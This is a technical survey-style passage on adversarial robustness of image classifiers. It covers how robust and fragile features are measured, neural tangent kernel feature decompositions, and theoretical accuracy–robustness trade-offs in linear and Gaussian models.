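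An extreme case shows why. Suppose the spurious signal always agrees with the label in training, and both signals have unit noise, with averages of 2y for the invariant signal and 1y for the spurious one. The best weights are then (2, 1). An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.5 lowers both averages by the same amount, which changes the weights to (1.5, 0.5), so the spurious signal's weight falls by a larger proportion. Accuracy on balanced data rises from 94.9% to 96.5%. If the averages are swapped, the spurious signal gains relative weight and accuracy falls from 53.9% to 52.2%. An ℓ2 perturbation shrinks both averages by the same proportion here, so the ratio of the weights stays the same.

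Standard adversarial training, which computes new perturbations at every step, gave similar patterns on the same synthetic data. But Wang and colleagues tested only linear classifiers with two inputs, and separability is hard to measure in photographs.

### What the causal results assume

The causal accounts depend on the graph being right. Ordinary data can't settle this in general, as the reversed two-signal example shows, but some graphs have implications that researchers can test. CausalAdv's graph requires style to be independent of the label. In Waterbirds, a data set of birds pasted onto backgrounds, 95% of the training images show the bird against its usual habitat, so the graph is wrong for that data set if the background is part of style. Where people assign the labels, researchers can also test directly what causes a label by editing an image and asking people to label it again.

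A second assumption is that one can separate content from style inside a network. CausalAdv's separation relies on a Gaussian assumption that can be tested. It is much harder to establish that the part it extracts as content causes the label, since nobody observes content directly. Data sets with known foregrounds and backgrounds allow a partial check, but only for the factors their makers chose to separate.

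The last assumption is that a norm-bounded change affects only style. Human judges can test this by labelling the altered images, and it fails for large budgets, as it did for the handwritten digits of Tramèr and colleagues. In some cases, the pixels alone don't determine whether the content or the style changed. In the example x = c + s, an adversary who moves x from 2 to 0 produces the same number that flipping either the content or the style would.

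## Measuring the usefulness and robustness of a network's own features

The definitions of usefulness and robustness apply to any function of the input, so researchers first have to decide which of a trained network's functions to test. Most use the units of the last hidden layer, because the network's class scores are weighted sums of those units. Springer and colleagues, for example, call each of these units a feature.

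### Scoring each unit

With two classes, the procedure for a unit j has four steps:

1. Run a set of held-out images through the network and record the unit's value z(x) for each one.
2. Compute the mean m and standard deviation s of these values, and define the feature f(x) = (z(x) − m)/s.
3. Average y·f(x) over the images to estimate usefulness. If the average is negative, use −f instead.
4. For each image, use PGD to search for the allowed change δ that makes y·f(x + δ) as low as possible, keeping m and s fixed. The average of these lowest values estimates robust usefulness.

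The images must be held out because a network fits its training images too well. With 10,000 images, the estimate also has a sampling error of up to about 0.01. A useless unit will therefore often appear to have a usefulness of around 0.01, because step 3 chooses the sign that makes the estimate positive. Choosing the sign on one half of the images and computing the averages on the other half removes this bias.

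With more than two classes, setting y to +1 for one class and −1 for all the others gives each unit a separate score for every class. Two attacks per image and unit are enough for any number of classes, because the label only determines whether the adversary should push the unit up or down.

Even so, the procedure requires a lot of computation. ResNet-50, a common image network, has 2,048 units in its last hidden layer. Attacking each unit once on each of 10,000 images with 20 steps of PGD takes about 410 million gradient computations, while attacking the network as a whole takes 200,000.

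Researchers have used parts of this procedure for other purposes. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) records the last-layer values of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. To visualise what one unit responds to, it alters an image over 500 steps to maximise that unit's value. The budget is 500, although the network was trained on ℓ2 changes of at most 3. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) uses PGD in the same way on standard and adversarially trained networks, starting from random noise or photographs. Step 4 is nearly the same computation with a much smaller budget.

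### Weak attacks and separate attacks

Because PGD can miss the worst change, the estimate of robust usefulness can be too high, and a fragile feature can be mistaken for a robust one. Benz and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with two methods at the same ℓ2 budget of 0.25. The network classified 29.24% of images correctly under PGD but only 17.09% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which targets the gap between class scores. For VGG16, an ImageNet network, PGD was slightly stronger, with 15.55% accuracy against 16.66% under Carlini–Wagner. A careful evaluation would run several attacks and keep the worst result for each image.

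Attacks on single units can also fail simply because the gradient is zero. In a ResNet, each last-layer unit is an average of ReLU outputs, which are zero whenever the input is negative. If all of those outputs are zero for an image, so is the gradient, and PGD has no direction in which to raise the unit.

Linear features avoid the problem because one can compute their worst case exactly. Goh used this to measure how much robust signal leaks into the mislabelled training sets, and tried two definitions of a robust feature for many classes. The first required the feature's robust usefulness to be at least zero for some class, at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. The second required the feature to come from a classifier whose predictions stay constant within that budget for at least 80% of test images, which is a condition on the classifier rather than the feature.

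Attacking each unit separately also exaggerates the damage, since a real attacker makes one change for all the units. Attacking the whole network once, as Mouton and colleagues do, takes less compute, but the result depends on the final layer's weights, because changing a unit that hardly affects the class scores does little to help the attack.

*One Neuron to Fool Them All* (2020) measures the influence of a single unit directly. The amount by which unit i must change for a rival class to catch up with the correct one is

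(score of correct class − score of rival) / (weight of unit i for rival − weight of unit i for correct class)

Suppose the scores are 9 for the correct class and 3 for the rival, and the unit's weights are −0.1 for the correct class and 0.4 for the rival. The unit must rise by 6/0.5 = 12 for the two scores to be equal. To find out whether a small change to the image could raise the unit that much, one has to compare 12 with the range that an attack on the unit can reach. A unit may meet the definition of fragile and still have too little effect to change the answer.

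### Rotating the layer

Treating individual units as features is questionable. For example, a layer's two units could carry x2 and a similar signal with independent noise. Each is non-robust, although their sum is robust. We can rotate these units into their sum and difference, each divided by √2, and adjust the final layer to match. Every class score stays the same, but the first new unit is a robust feature and the second is pure noise.

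The same classifier therefore has two non-robust features in one description and none in the other. A claim such as "60% of this network's features are non-robust" depends on the coordinates as well as the network. It also depends on the layer. Yang and colleagues found that stability under image corruptions falls with depth.

Measures of the whole network don't have this problem. Benz and colleagues treat the network as one set of features, and measure its usefulness by standard accuracy and its robust usefulness by robust accuracy. To measure robustness alone, they use the cosine similarity between the gradient of the loss at an image and the gradient at a slightly noisy copy. This similarity fell over time under standard training but stayed close to 1 under adversarial training. They concluded that networks learn mainly robust features first and non-robust ones later.

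However, the gradient of a linear classifier points in the same direction everywhere, so its similarity is always 1. By this measure, the rule "answer with the sign of x2" is perfectly robust, although an adversary can reduce its accuracy to 15.9%. The measure detects changes in the gradient's direction, which are only one source of fragility.

Crawford and colleagues instead measured how large a change must be to alter the features a network shares with copies of itself. They computed attacks from the average of the copies and recorded the smallest change that fooled the original network. On CIFAR-10 this smallest change averaged 0.38 in ℓ2 after standard training and 1.61 after adversarial training. They also tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that perturbs the network's weights instead of its inputs. It cut the share of successful attacks that they classed as bugs from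 39.6% to 16.2% at an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255. But the average smallest change was still 0.38, so the method seems to have removed quirks of individual networks without making the shared features more robust.

### Features from the neural tangent kernel

A single number for the whole network does not show which of its features are fragile. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* gives a way to list a network's features without choosing coordinates for a layer.

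The *neural tangent kernel* is a measure of how strongly training on one image affects the network's output on another. Let ∇f(x) be the list of derivatives of the output f(x) with respect to all the weights. The kernel is the product of two such lists:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

A small training step on x′ moves the weights along ∇f(x′), which changes the output at x in proportion to K(x, x′). In most networks the kernel changes during training. But as Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023) explain in their lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics*, the kernel of an extremely wide network, suitably initialised and trained in small steps, stays almost constant. One can then write down what the network will predict without training it. For training images X with labels Y and a squared loss, the prediction is

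f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ Y

Here K(X, X) is the table of kernel values for all pairs of training images, and K(x, X) is the list of kernel values between the new image x and each training image.

Tsilivis and Kempe split this prediction into parts using the eigenvectors of the table. An eigenvector v is a pattern of values across the training images, and its eigenvalue λ measures how strongly the kernel expresses that pattern. Each eigenvector gives one feature:

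fᵢ(x) = (1/λᵢ) · (K(x, X)·vᵢ) · (vᵢ·Y)

The factor vᵢ·Y measures how well the pattern matches the labels, and K(x, X)·vᵢ measures how much the new image shares that pattern. There are as many features as training images, and they add up exactly to the full prediction. The gradient of the prediction is likewise the sum of the features' gradients, so one can trace an adversarial change back to the features that contributed to it.

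The eigenvalues also determine the order in which the network learns the patterns. The training error along pattern i shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλᵢt), where η is the learning rate and t is time. If one pattern's eigenvalue is 100 times another's, then by the time the error along the first has fallen by 99%, the error along the second has fallen by less than 5%.

Tsilivis and Kempe applied the method to seven kernels, for fully connected and convolutional networks of different depths. The tasks were telling cars from planes, with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each, and recognising the ten handwritten digits in MNIST. They scored each feature by its accuracy on held-out images, before and after a one-step attack on that feature alone. The ℓ∞ budgets were 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST.

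The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, so a wide network learns robust features first. Many features with smaller eigenvalues were useful but had almost no accuracy under attack. The leading features were much the same in all seven kernels, and some were easy to interpret. For example, the fourth seemed to represent an image's dominant colour and the fifth its horizontal edges. The useful but fragile features looked like random noise.

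The individual scores warrant caution. A one-step attack is weaker than PGD, so some features may be more fragile than they appear. The kernel also describes only very wide networks that barely change during training. Within that limit it works well. Attacks computed from the kernel alone fooled real two-layer networks, 1,000 or 10,000 units wide, about as often as attacks computed from the networks themselves. Both kinds of attack eventually reduced robust accuracy to zero.

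### Keeping only the robust features

If the fragile features cause the vulnerability, deleting them should produce a robust classifier. Tsilivis and Kempe ranked the features by their accuracy under attack and built a series of kernels, each keeping a few more of the most robust features. For classifying cars against planes, this gave some robustness, which was highest at an intermediate number of features. For classifying digits, every kernel that was reasonably accurate was vulnerable. They concluded that the robust features of a standard network are probably not enough to make a classifier robust, and that some form of adversarial training is needed.

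This doesn't contradict the rule that a positive combination of robust features is robust, because that rule applies to correlation, and Tsilivis and Kempe define robustness by accuracy. Suppose that three features, under attack, each have y·f equal to 1 on two thirds of the inputs and −3 on the remaining third, with a different third for each feature. Each is right 67% of the time under attack, which counts as robust by accuracy. Yet their sum is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 on every input, so a classifier that adds them is always wrong. By correlation, each feature averages −1/3 under attack, so none of them counts as robust. It isn't known whether this happened with the digits, but the example shows that ranking features by accuracy doesn't guarantee a robust sum. Theorists have also proved that, for some kinds of data, no classifier built on a fixed kernel of this type can be robust.

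Tsilivis and Kempe also tracked the kernel of a convolutional network during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Unlike the fixed kernels, this one changed quickly in the first few epochs and then almost stopped, whereas under standard training it kept growing for much longer. Its 20 largest eigenvalues accounted for more of its total size than under standard training. Since the top features of the fixed kernels were the robust ones, they inferred that adversarial training makes the network rely more on robust features and also changes what those features are.

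### Fragile parts of robust features

Deleting fragile features assumes that one can separate them from the robust ones. Springer and colleagues tested whether fragile features respond to small parts of robust patterns or to quirks of the data set that have nothing to do with the visible object. In the first case, a network might recognise the shape of a whole dog robustly, and also respond to the texture of its nose in a way that a tiny change can reverse.

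They trained networks on the altered, mislabelled images of Ilyas and colleagues, so that only fragile features could help the networks learn the correct classes. They then rebuilt the test images with an adversarially trained network, using the method Ilyas and colleagues had used for their robust training set, so that, as far as possible, only robust features predicted the label. If the fragile features were unrelated to the robust ones, the networks should have done no better than chance on these images. A network trained under a fixed relabelling rule should have done worse than chance, because it had learned to associate the visible content with the wrong classes.

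The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10% accuracy. The last three columns differ in the ℓ2 budget used to train the robust network.

| Training images | Original test images | Rebuilt, budget 1/16 | Rebuilt, budget 1/4 | Rebuilt, budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.1% | 79.9% | 75.1% | 56.3% |
| Altered, random targets | 46.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 21.4% |
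| Altered, fixed rule | 21.9% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 13.2% |

The networks trained on random targets scored about twice the chance rate, but some robust signal leaks into their training images. With the fixed rule, which controls for this leakage, networks beat chance by only 1 to 3 percentage points. The evidence was stronger on nine ImageNet classes, where the fixed-rule network scored between 21.8% and 24.4% on the rebuilt images, compared with a chance rate of 11.1%.

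These results depend on the rebuilt images containing no independent fragile signals, which is doubtful. Crawford and colleagues trained a standard network on such images and attacked it with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. By their measure, only 9.6% of the successful attacks were bugs, so the rest mostly changed features that copies of the network shared. They also rebuilt the images using this network in place of the robust one. The results looked like the unrelated starting images and not like the target class, as happens with an ordinary fragile network.

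Crawford and colleagues take this as support for entanglement, the idea that robust features contain fragile ones. But it also means that Springer and colleagues' networks could have succeeded on the rebuilt images by using fragile signals that were never part of a robust pattern. Telling these explanations apart would require images whose robust and fragile signals are known in advance.

### Fragile features in medical images

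Other studies measure the contribution of fragile features by comparing whole networks. On each of their five sets of medical images, Mouton and colleagues compared the network trained on altered images with random targets to an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, all with the same architecture. They averaged accuracy over the classes so that rare diagnoses counted as much as common ones. The images were 32 by 32 pixels, and the ℓ∞ budget was 4/255.

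On all five data sets, the ordinary network was the most accurate on unaltered images, followed by the adversarially trained network and then the one trained only on fragile features. On retinal scans, the ordinary network scored 82.90% and the adversarially trained one 72.60%, but when the scans were corrupted, the ordinary network scored 27.72% and the adversarially trained one 60.90%. Corruptions also reversed the order of these two networks on the tissue slides. Under a strong adversarial attack, the ordinary networks scored almost zero on all five data sets, while the adversarially trained ones scored between 57% and 74%.

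The ten-point loss on unaltered scans may overestimate what fragile features add, because part of it may come from having too few images. Robust training can need far more data than standard training. In one Gaussian problem that Cagnetta and colleagues describe, a single example is enough for an accurate classifier, while a robust one needs a number of examples that grows with the square root of the input's dimension.

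### Images on which fragile features mislead

Usefulness is an average, so a useful feature can still point to the wrong class for a particular group of images. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such images among ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. They classified each unaltered photograph with a standard ResNet-50 and with one trained adversarially at an ℓ2 budget of 1, then sorted the photographs by which network was right.

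| Correct network | Photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 33,071 | 66.14% |
| Standard only | 5,002 | 10.00% |
| Adversarially trained only | 2,140 | 4.28% |
| Neither | 9,787 | 19.57% |

The standard network got 2,862 more photographs right than the adversarially trained one, a difference of 5.7 percentage points. But the adversarially trained network got 2,140 photographs right that the standard one got wrong. Zhang and colleagues call these photographs the "Jammed Set". Across 17 adversarially trained networks of various designs, the set made up between 3.1% and 5.3% of the photographs.

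To test whether fragile patterns caused these mistakes, they removed fine detail from the photographs with a filter. The standard network then classified 31.8% of the jammed photographs correctly, up from zero. On photographs that both networks had classified correctly, the filter reduced the standard network's accuracy from 100% to 85.1%. They also combined the fine detail of a jammed photograph with the broad structure of one that both networks had classified correctly. The network gave only 0.17% of these hybrids the jammed photograph's wrong label, so the fine detail that misled it in the original picture did not carry that label over to other images.

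Removing the outer 2% of each photograph and enlarging the rest moved 738 photographs out of the Jammed Set and 873 others into it. Zhang and colleagues argue that small changes redistribute the harm from fragile features without reducing it.

Much of this might occur even if fragile features played no special role. The standard network gets every jammed photograph wrong by construction, so almost any change to them can only raise its accuracy on them. Two standard networks trained from different random starting points would disagree on some photographs, and a slight crop would change which ones. The standard network's average confidence was 0.517 on the jammed photographs, compared with 0.661 on those that only it got right, so many of the jammed ones may have been borderline cases.

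The sets also depended heavily on the networks used to define them. Two Jammed Sets defined with the same architecture but different adversarial budgets shared 40% to 47% of their combined photographs. Sets defined with different architectures usually shared less than 15%, so a photograph that misleads one network will often not mislead another.

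## One strong signal against many weak ones: the linear model

The signals inside a trained network are hard to separate, so theorists also study invented problems whose signals they choose themselves. Tsipras and colleagues invented one to explain why adversarial training reduces accuracy, and it is simple enough to work through in full.

### One coordinate against ten thousand

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the input has d + 1 coordinates:

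- The strong coordinate x1 equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of the d weak coordinates is Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1. Once the label is fixed, all the coordinates are independent of one another.

Let d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and p = 0.95. The strong coordinate matches the label 95% of the time, while the sign of a single weak coordinate matches it only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak coordinates has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

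An ℓ∞ adversary that can change each coordinate by up to 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak coordinate. This moves their average from 0.03y to −0.03y and cuts the averaging rule's accuracy to 0.13%. The strong coordinate x1 is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign, and a classifier that uses only x1 keeps its 95% accuracy.

The attack depends only on the label, so it works on any classifier that relies on the weak coordinates, whatever training sample it learned from. Tsipras and colleagues suggest this is one reason adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

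### Why very high accuracy rules out robustness

A cleverer classifier might combine the two kinds of signal and do well by both measures. Tsipras and colleagues proved that this is impossible. If a classifier has a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ budget of 2η or more is at most

pδ / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 this bound is 19δ, so a classifier that correctly classifies 99% of unaltered inputs gets at most 19% right under attack.

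The proof uses only the attack above, which subtracts 2ηy from each weak coordinate and leaves x1 alone. After the attack, the weak coordinates have exactly the distribution of the opposite label. Attacked inputs with label +1 and a correct strong coordinate therefore have the same distribution as ordinary inputs with label −1 and a wrong strong coordinate. The classifier cannot tell the two groups apart, so higher accuracy on one means lower accuracy on the other.

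Let e1 be the classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs where the strong coordinate is right, and e2 its error rate where the strong coordinate is wrong. Then

standard error = p·e1 + (1 − p)·e2

accuracy under attack = p·e2 + (1 − p)·e1

Since p is at least one half, the second line is at most p/(1 − p) times the first. The first is at most δ, which gives the bound. A stronger attack could only lower the accuracy further.

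The bound is nearly exact in this example. The rule "follow x1, unless the weak average points the other way by more than 0.0216" corrects 80% of the strong coordinate's mistakes, so its standard accuracy is 99.0%, but its robust accuracy is 19.0%. Raising standard accuracy from 95% to 99% therefore lowers robust accuracy by 76 points. To beat 95% standard accuracy, a classifier has to overrule the strong coordinate when the weak ones disagree with it, and the adversary can create that disagreement at will.

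### What the theorem assumes

The theorem holds for every classifier, however complicated, even with unlimited training data. The weak coordinates need not be Gaussian, as long as shifting their distribution in one class gives their distribution in the other. The proof requires equally common labels, a perturbation budget of at least 2η, and a strong coordinate that is sometimes wrong, because x1 alone would be a perfect classifier if p were 1.

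The independence assumption matters more. If the weak coordinates behaved differently whenever x1 was wrong, a classifier might distinguish those cases from attacks. The model also has no second robust signal that could correct x1. Suppose the input had another coordinate that was 1 whenever x1 was right and −1 whenever it was wrong. Multiplying the two would give the label every time, and an attack of 0.06 would not change the prediction.

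So the theorem applies to photographs only if some of the information that predicts their labels is available only from fragile features. People seem to be a counterexample, since they recognise objects accurately and small changes don't fool them. Tsipras and colleagues replied that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use fragile signals that people ignore. They added that even where an accurate and robust classifier exists, trained networks might still rely on fragile signals and lose accuracy when robust training stops them from using those signals.

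A more recent result seems to contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved, for classifiers of any form, that the decision boundary of a robust classifier lies within a distance of order √ε of the best possible boundary, or of order ε if that boundary is regular enough. They contrast this with earlier results about simple classes of classifiers, but the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues is not limited to simple classifiers.

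The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues bound a distance between boundaries, and with thousands of coordinates many inputs can lie within a short distance of a boundary. Their bound also describes what happens as the budget shrinks. In the example, shrinking the budget to 0.01 does remove most of the conflict, since the weak average then keeps 97.7% accuracy under attack. But a budget of 2η is enough to cause the conflict, and η can be as small as 3/√d with the average still right more than 99% of the time without an attack. A harmful change can therefore be smaller when there are more weak coordinates.

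### The same data under an ℓ2 adversary

Pooled weak signals resist ℓ2 changes much better than ℓ∞ changes, as the earlier example of features A and B showed. Here an ℓ2 adversary needs a budget of η√d = 3 to reduce the average of the weak signals to zero, and 6 to reverse it as the ℓ∞ adversary did.

| ℓ2 budget | Accuracy of the weak average | Accuracy of the strong coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% | 95% |
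| 0.5 | 99.4% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 0% |

Under an ℓ2 attack, the strong coordinate fails first, because an adversary with a budget above 1 can reverse the sign of x1 by perturbing that coordinate alone. At a budget of 0.5, the averaging rule is the better classifier with or without an attack, so accuracy and robustness don't conflict. The conflict in the theorem comes from combining this data with the ℓ∞ norm.

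### What standard training learns

The theorem shows that an accurate classifier must be fragile here, but not that training will find the accurate one. To settle that, Tsipras and colleagues analysed a linear classifier with weights w, trained to minimise

E[ max(0, 1 − y·wᵀx) ] + (λ/2)·‖w‖²

The first term is the *hinge loss*, which is zero when the label times the score is at least 1 and grows linearly as that product falls below 1. The second term penalises large weights. They choose λ so that the squared weights add up to 1.

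At the optimum, all the weak coordinates must have the same weight. Swapping the weights of two of them doesn't change the average loss, because the two have the same distribution. Since the hinge loss is convex, averaging the original and swapped weights cannot raise the average loss, and it lowers the penalty if the two weights differ. We can therefore replace the weak coordinates with a single number z, their sum divided by √d, which has mean 3y and variance 1 in the example.

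That leaves two weights to choose. Putting all the weight on x1 gives an average loss of 0.1, since 5% of inputs each have a loss of 2, while putting it all on z gives a loss of only 0.008. The best mixture puts a weight of about 0.9 on z and 0.44 on x1, and its loss is about 0.004. It correctly classifies 99.95% of ordinary inputs but only about 0.5% of attacked ones.

This classifier relies mostly on the weak coordinates, even though each has a weight of only 0.009, about a fiftieth of the weight on x1. Together, the 10,000 weak coordinates add an average of 2.7 to the score in favor of the correct class, while x1 adds 0.4.

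Tsipras and colleagues proved in general that when η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, standard training gives more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy at a budget of 2η. The example falls slightly short of their condition, which requires η of at least 0.04, but the direct calculation gives the same result.

### What exact adversarial training learns

For a linear classifier, one can write down the worst attack and put it straight into the loss. An ℓ∞ adversary lowers the label times the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so adversarial training minimises

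E[ max(0, 1 − y·wᵀx + ε·‖w‖₁) ] + (λ/2)·‖w‖²

where ‖w‖₁ is that sum. Consider a positive weight w on one weak coordinate. It lowers the quantity inside the brackets by 0.03w on average, through the signal, and raises it by 0.06w, through the attack. The net effect is a rise of 0.03w plus some independent noise. Because the hinge loss is convex and never falls as that quantity grows, neither the rise nor the noise can reduce the average loss. Setting the weight to zero is therefore at least as good for the loss, and it strictly reduces the penalty.

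Exact adversarial training thus drops every weak coordinate and keeps x1 once the budget reaches η, half the budget that the impossibility theorem requires. The resulting classifier is 95% accurate with or without an attack, for any budget below 1.

### When the attack and the classifier take turns

For deep networks, adversarial training has to alternate between attacks and weight updates instead. Balcan and colleagues showed that alternating can fail even for a linear classifier. In their version, each round has two steps:

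1. The attacker finds the worst attack on the current classifier.
2. The classifier retrains on the attacked data until it reaches the lowest loss, with the attack held fixed.

They proved that if a non-robust feature has a positive weight in one round, its weight in the next round is zero or negative, and if it has a negative weight, the next is zero or positive. A feature is non-robust here if its class average is no larger than the budget. In the example, the first classifier has positive weights on the weak coordinates, so the attacker pushes their averages from 0.03y to −0.03y. In the attacked data a negative value now indicates label +1, and the retrained classifier learns negative weights. The attacker then pushes the original averages up to 0.09y, and the next classifier learns positive weights again.

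The averages in the training data keep alternating between −0.03y and 0.09y, so the weights never settle. Every other classifier gets more than 99% of unaltered inputs wrong, and all of them fail on nearly every attacked input. This happens because the retraining step treats the attack as fixed, whereas the loss in the exact method includes the attacker's response to any change in the weights.

Balcan and colleagues proved that training does not converge when the budget is more than twice each weak average, there are enough non-robust features, and λ is large enough. Their condition is much stricter than necessary. With η = 0.03 and unit variance, its simplified form holds at p = 0.95 only if there are more than ten million weak coordinates, but the weights in the example already cycle with 10,000.

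The experiments agree with the theory. On synthetic data with p = 0.7 and about 2,000 weak coordinates, exact adversarial training reached 70% standard and robust accuracy, as expected if it uses only x1. Alternating training reached 100% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Its standard accuracy did not swing from round to round, because the weights on the weak coordinates did not all change sign together. At any time, some were positive and some negative, and the positive weights were larger.

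They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 0s from 1s at an ℓ∞ budget of 64/255, with five gradient steps per round. After ten rounds, the exact method had a robust accuracy of about 80% and the alternating one about 20%. With one gradient step per round, the two methods did about equally well. With two steps, the alternating method lost about 10 points of robust accuracy, and with three, nearly 20. Adversarial training of deep networks normally makes new attacks for every weight update, so it is closer to the one-step case. The result is better read as a warning against fitting a fixed set of attacks too closely than as a prediction that ordinary adversarial training will fail.

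### The equilibrium

Balcan and colleagues treat adversarial training as a game between the attacker and the classifier. A *Nash equilibrium* of the game is an attack and a classifier where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. They proved that an equilibrium always exists and that all equilibria share the same classifier, which puts zero weight on the non-robust features.

The equilibrium attack uses the adversary's full budget of 0.06 only on x1. It moves each weak average by 0.03, to zero, so the weak coordinates carry no information about the label and the classifier gives them zero weight. The attacker therefore gains nothing by moving them further. An attack that used the full 0.06 on the weak coordinates could not be part of an equilibrium, because it would make them informative again, with the opposite sign.

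These results assume that the class averages are symmetric and that the coordinates are independent given the label, but the distributions can otherwise have any shape. Under these assumptions, the exact method also gives every non-robust feature a weight of zero.

### How much of the cost comes from fragile features

In the example, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy from 99.95% to 95%, entirely because the classifier drops the weak coordinates. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, more broadly attributes a related quantity, the gap between the same classifier's performance on ordinary and attacked inputs, entirely to non-robust features.

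Suppose that a classifier's score is a sum of features and that its performance is the average of label times score. Suppose also that an attack leaves the robust features unchanged and exactly reverses the sign of the non-robust ones. The attack then lowers performance by twice the contribution of the non-robust features, because the robust contribution is the same before and after. For the classifier from standard training, the weak coordinates contribute 2.7 to the average before the attack and −2.7 after it, so performance drops by 5.4.

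The conclusion is close to an assumption, because features that an attack cannot change cannot contribute to a gap. It also depends on measuring performance by an average score. For other losses, Liu gives an upper bound proportional to the average of label times the non-robust part. This bound can fail when the non-robust part agrees with the label on half the inputs and disagrees equally strongly on the other half. The average is then zero, and so is the bound, but reversing the non-robust part can still change the loss. Averaging the absolute size of the non-robust part instead gives a valid bound. The gap Liu analyses is also different from the accuracy a network loses through adversarial training, which could have other causes, such as too few training images.

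That second cost varies a great deal in practice. Bunzel compared robust models with undefended ones of the same or a similar architecture:

| Data set and budget | Average change in standard accuracy |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | −7.6 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | −8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | −17.5 points |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes. The loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 is smaller for ℓ2 than for ℓ∞, as one would expect if networks pool many faint signals, but Bunzel attributes the difference to the ℓ2 budget being a weaker threat. Of the 184 models with a matched baseline, only two were more accurate than their baseline, each by about 0.4 points.

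Training on a mixture of ordinary and attacked images does not remove the trade-off between standard and robust accuracy. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, standard training gave 92.20% standard accuracy and no robust accuracy, while adversarial training gave 79.57% and 41.93%. Training on half ordinary and half attacked images gave 84.72% and 37.56%, so it had higher standard accuracy than adversarial training but lower robust accuracy.

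## Gaussian classes with unequal variances

In the linear model of Tsipras and colleagues, standard training relies on fragile coordinates because there are thousands of them. Standard training can also rely on a single fragile coordinate if it has very little noise, as x2 does in the two-signal example. Ilyas and colleagues based their theoretical model on differences in noise.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Given the label, the input x is Gaussian with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The two classes therefore have the same shape and opposite means. In the two-signal example, μ = (1, 0.2) and Σ is diagonal with variances 1 and 0.0025.

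### Why low noise earns a large weight

The learner in this model uses *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the μ and Σ that make the training data most probable. With unlimited data, it recovers the true values. It then assigns a new input to the class under which that input is more probable. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is 2xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, so the prediction is the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. If the coordinates are independent given the label, the weight on coordinate i is

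w_i = μ_i / σ_i²

where σ_i² is its variance. Halving a coordinate's noise quadruples its weight. In the example, the weights are 1 and 0.2/0.0025 = 80.

To check what these weights do, we can use two formulas that Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, state for any linear classifier on such data:

standard accuracy = Φ( μᵀw / √(wᵀΣw) )

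robust accuracy = Φ( (μᵀw − ε‖w‖_*) / √(wᵀΣw) )

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t, and ‖w‖_* is the dual norm of the weights. For w = (1, 80), μᵀw is 17, √(wᵀΣw) is 4.12 and the Euclidean length of w is 80.0. The standard accuracy is Φ(4.12) = 99.998%, the highest any classifier can reach on this data. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, the robust accuracy is Φ((17 − 20)/4.12) = 23.3%, compared with 77.3% for a classifier that uses only x1.

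At the average input of class +1, x1 contributes 2 to the log ratio and x2 contributes 32, for a total of 34. The attack works because moving x2 by 0.25 lowers the ratio by 40, which makes it negative.

### Vulnerability as a mismatch between two distances

The *Mahalanobis distance* measures the size of a change using the data's standard deviations as units. By this measure, a change of 0.25 has length 0.25 if it moves x1 and length 5 if it moves x2. An ℓ2 adversary can make either change within the same budget. The first theorem of Ilyas and colleagues gives a formula for the harm from this mismatch.

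To derive it, let v = x − yμ be the input's deviation from its class mean. Apart from constants, twice the negative log-likelihood is the sum of v_i²/σ_i². Instead of keeping to a fixed budget, the adversary pays C times the squared length of its change, so it maximises

Σ_i [ (v_i + δ_i)²/σ_i² − C·δ_i² ]

Setting the derivative to zero gives δ_i = v_i/(Cσ_i² − 1). The attack multiplies each deviation by Cσ_i²/(Cσ_i² − 1), which pushes the input further from its own class mean. Because v_i²/σ_i² averages 1, the attack raises the average loss, leaving out the adversary's payment, by

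Σ_i [ (Cσ_i²/(Cσ_i² − 1))² − 1 ]

The price C must be above 1/σ_i² for every coordinate, or the adversary could raise the loss without limit.

Ilyas and colleagues state the theorem with a penalty of C times the length of the change, not its square. That can't be right, because the loss grows with the square of the change and would eventually exceed any such penalty. Their appendix derives the best attack from a lemma about the squared length, and the closed form follows from that.

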